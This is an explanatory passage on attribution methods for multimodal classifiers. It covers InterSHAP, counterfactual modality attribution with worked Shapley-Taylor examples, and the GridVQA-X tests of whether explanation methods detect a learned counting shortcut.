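Researchers also use "redundancy" for a property of the data. *Foundations of Multisensory Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the example of someone smiling while telling an obviously humorous joke, where both inputs carry the same information. A model can still add 1 to its score for the smile and 1 for the words. The pair credit is then zero, because each input adds the same amount whether or not the other is present.

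### Explaining whole inputs

InterSHAP, which Swift and colleagues applied to brain tumours, treats each input as one player, so it needs only four scores for each example. *MSCR* (2026) describes InterSHAP's result as the share of the model's output behaviour that comes from interactions between the inputs.

In the version for brain tumours, the share uses absolute values, so both synergy and redundancy raise it. When Swift and colleagues checked their code on artificial data, they expected a share of about 100% for pure synergy and 30% to 50% for pure redundancy. A higher share is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to combine complementary information. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) infers such learning from increases of 5.8% to 7.3% on one dataset and 1.3% to 2.5% on another. The sign of the interactions would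 help show whether that inference is right.

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses realistic edited versions of the inputs as the baseline, instead of blank or average ones. Its method, counterfactual modality attribution, uses generative models to search for small changes to the picture and text that make the classifier choose another answer. It then scores all four combinations of original and edited picture and text.

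Suppose the log-odds of the original answer are 3 for the original pair, 1.5 with only the text edited, −1 with only the picture edited, and −2 with both edited. The Shapley-Taylor credits are:

- **Picture:** 1.5 − (−2) = 3.5
- **Text:** −1 − (−2) = 1
- **Interaction:** 3 − 1.5 − (−1) + (−2) = 0.5

The credits add up to 5, the difference in score between the original and fully edited pairs. As with a runner-up baseline in image search, they explain why the model gave this answer instead of the one it gives to a similar input. Content that the edits don't change gets no credit of its own, however important it is to both answers.

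The result depends on which edit the search finds. If the edit changes only the picture, the text is the same in all four combinations. The text and the interaction then get exactly zero, even if a small change to the text could also have reversed the answer.

Hasić and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on the picture and another to rely on the text. Their method, counterfactual attribution, and InterSHAP both identified the right input in all 100 test cases for each classifier. The two methods were also nearly equal at detecting predictions that followed a planted shortcut, such as a hospital marker on a chest X-ray. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, counterfactual attribution scored 0.987 on digits and InterSHAP scored 0.985, while both scored 1.000 on X-rays. The groups in this test had at most 15 inputs each.

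The edits help more with finding the shortcut. On X-rays, the overlap between the edited area and the hidden marker was 0.84 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.15 for the best competing method. Generating the edits takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor.

The method also works with commercial models that return probabilities for their answers. In a test on 47 skin disease cases, the picture's average share of the credit for Qwen3.8 Omni Flash's answers fell from 42% with short case descriptions to 16% with long ones, while the text's share rose from 30% to 53%. This is consistent with the model relying more on text when there is more of it, though the cases may have differed in other ways too.

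### Testing the methods on a known shortcut

*GridVQA-X* (Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations on grids of coloured shapes. A typical question is "How many red squares are left of the blue circle?" The red squares to the left are the targets, and the blue circle is an anchor.

They made two datasets and trained the same type of model, MDETR, on each. In the first, red squares also appear in the wrong places, so the model has to check positions. In the second, every red square is in the right place, so the model can ignore the circle and count red squares. The second model was 100% accurate on its own dataset but only 49% accurate on the first, which confirms that it had learned the shortcut.

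The researchers measured what share of each heat map's credit fell on the targets and anchors, and how closely the highlighted area matched those objects. The table shows averages for grids with few objects. *MultiViz* (2022) measures interactions by squaring second derivatives, so it can't distinguish positive interactions from negative ones.

| Method | Credit on targets and anchors, position model | Credit on targets and anchors, shortcut model | Overlap with objects, position model |
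|---|---|---|---|
| MultiSHAP | 62% | 69% | 0.53 |
| MultiViz | 44% | 44% | 0.05 |
| DIME | 25% | 23% | 0.21 |

MultiSHAP located objects best, but it also credited red squares in the wrong places. DIME spread credit widely, and MultiViz highlighted scattered fragments. Belsare and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can distinguish real spatial reasoning from the shortcut.

The averages don't fully support this, because each model was explained on its own dataset. In the shortcut dataset, all the red squares are targets, so a faithful explanation of a model that counts red squares should put much of its credit on targets. MultiSHAP's higher figure for the shortcut model may therefore be correct. Explaining both models on the first dataset is a fairer comparison, since only the shortcut model should depend heavily on the misplaced squares.

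Even the position model may respond to those squares when parts of the picture are hidden. If a mask hides the blue circle, the model may count every visible red square. A misplaced square would then affect the score under some masks, even though removing it from the full picture would not change the score. Measuring second differences with the circle always visible would show whether this accounts for MultiSHAP's misplaced credit.

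A pair table also can't show that the model compared two objects' positions. Suppose a score is 1 if the mask keeps "red square", "left of", "blue circle" and the two objects, and 0 otherwise. The dividend belongs to all five features together, and the Shapley interaction index gives each of the six cross-input pairs 1/4. "Left of" therefore gets the same credit with each object as the objects' own names do, so the table shows only that the features work together.

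Belsare and colleagues also tested EMAP and InterSHAP, which give a single interaction share for the whole model or example. They expected this share to rise with the number of anchors in the question. For the position model, it fell as the number of anchors rose from one to three, from 0.82 to 0.67 with EMAP and from 0.92 to 0.63 with InterSHAP.

But neither measure implies that the share should rise. If an answer requires both the picture and the question, the interaction can account for the whole score with one anchor or with three. The interaction's share may even fall if longer questions are easier to guess. In sparse grids, for example, "1" was the right answer to 37% of counting questions with three anchors.

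The paper also criticises EMAP for attributing about 60% of the shortcut model's performance to interactions. But counting red squares requires both inputs, because the question specifies what to count and the picture shows how many there are. A high interaction share is therefore correct for this shortcut, and EMAP can't be expected to reveal the shortcut.
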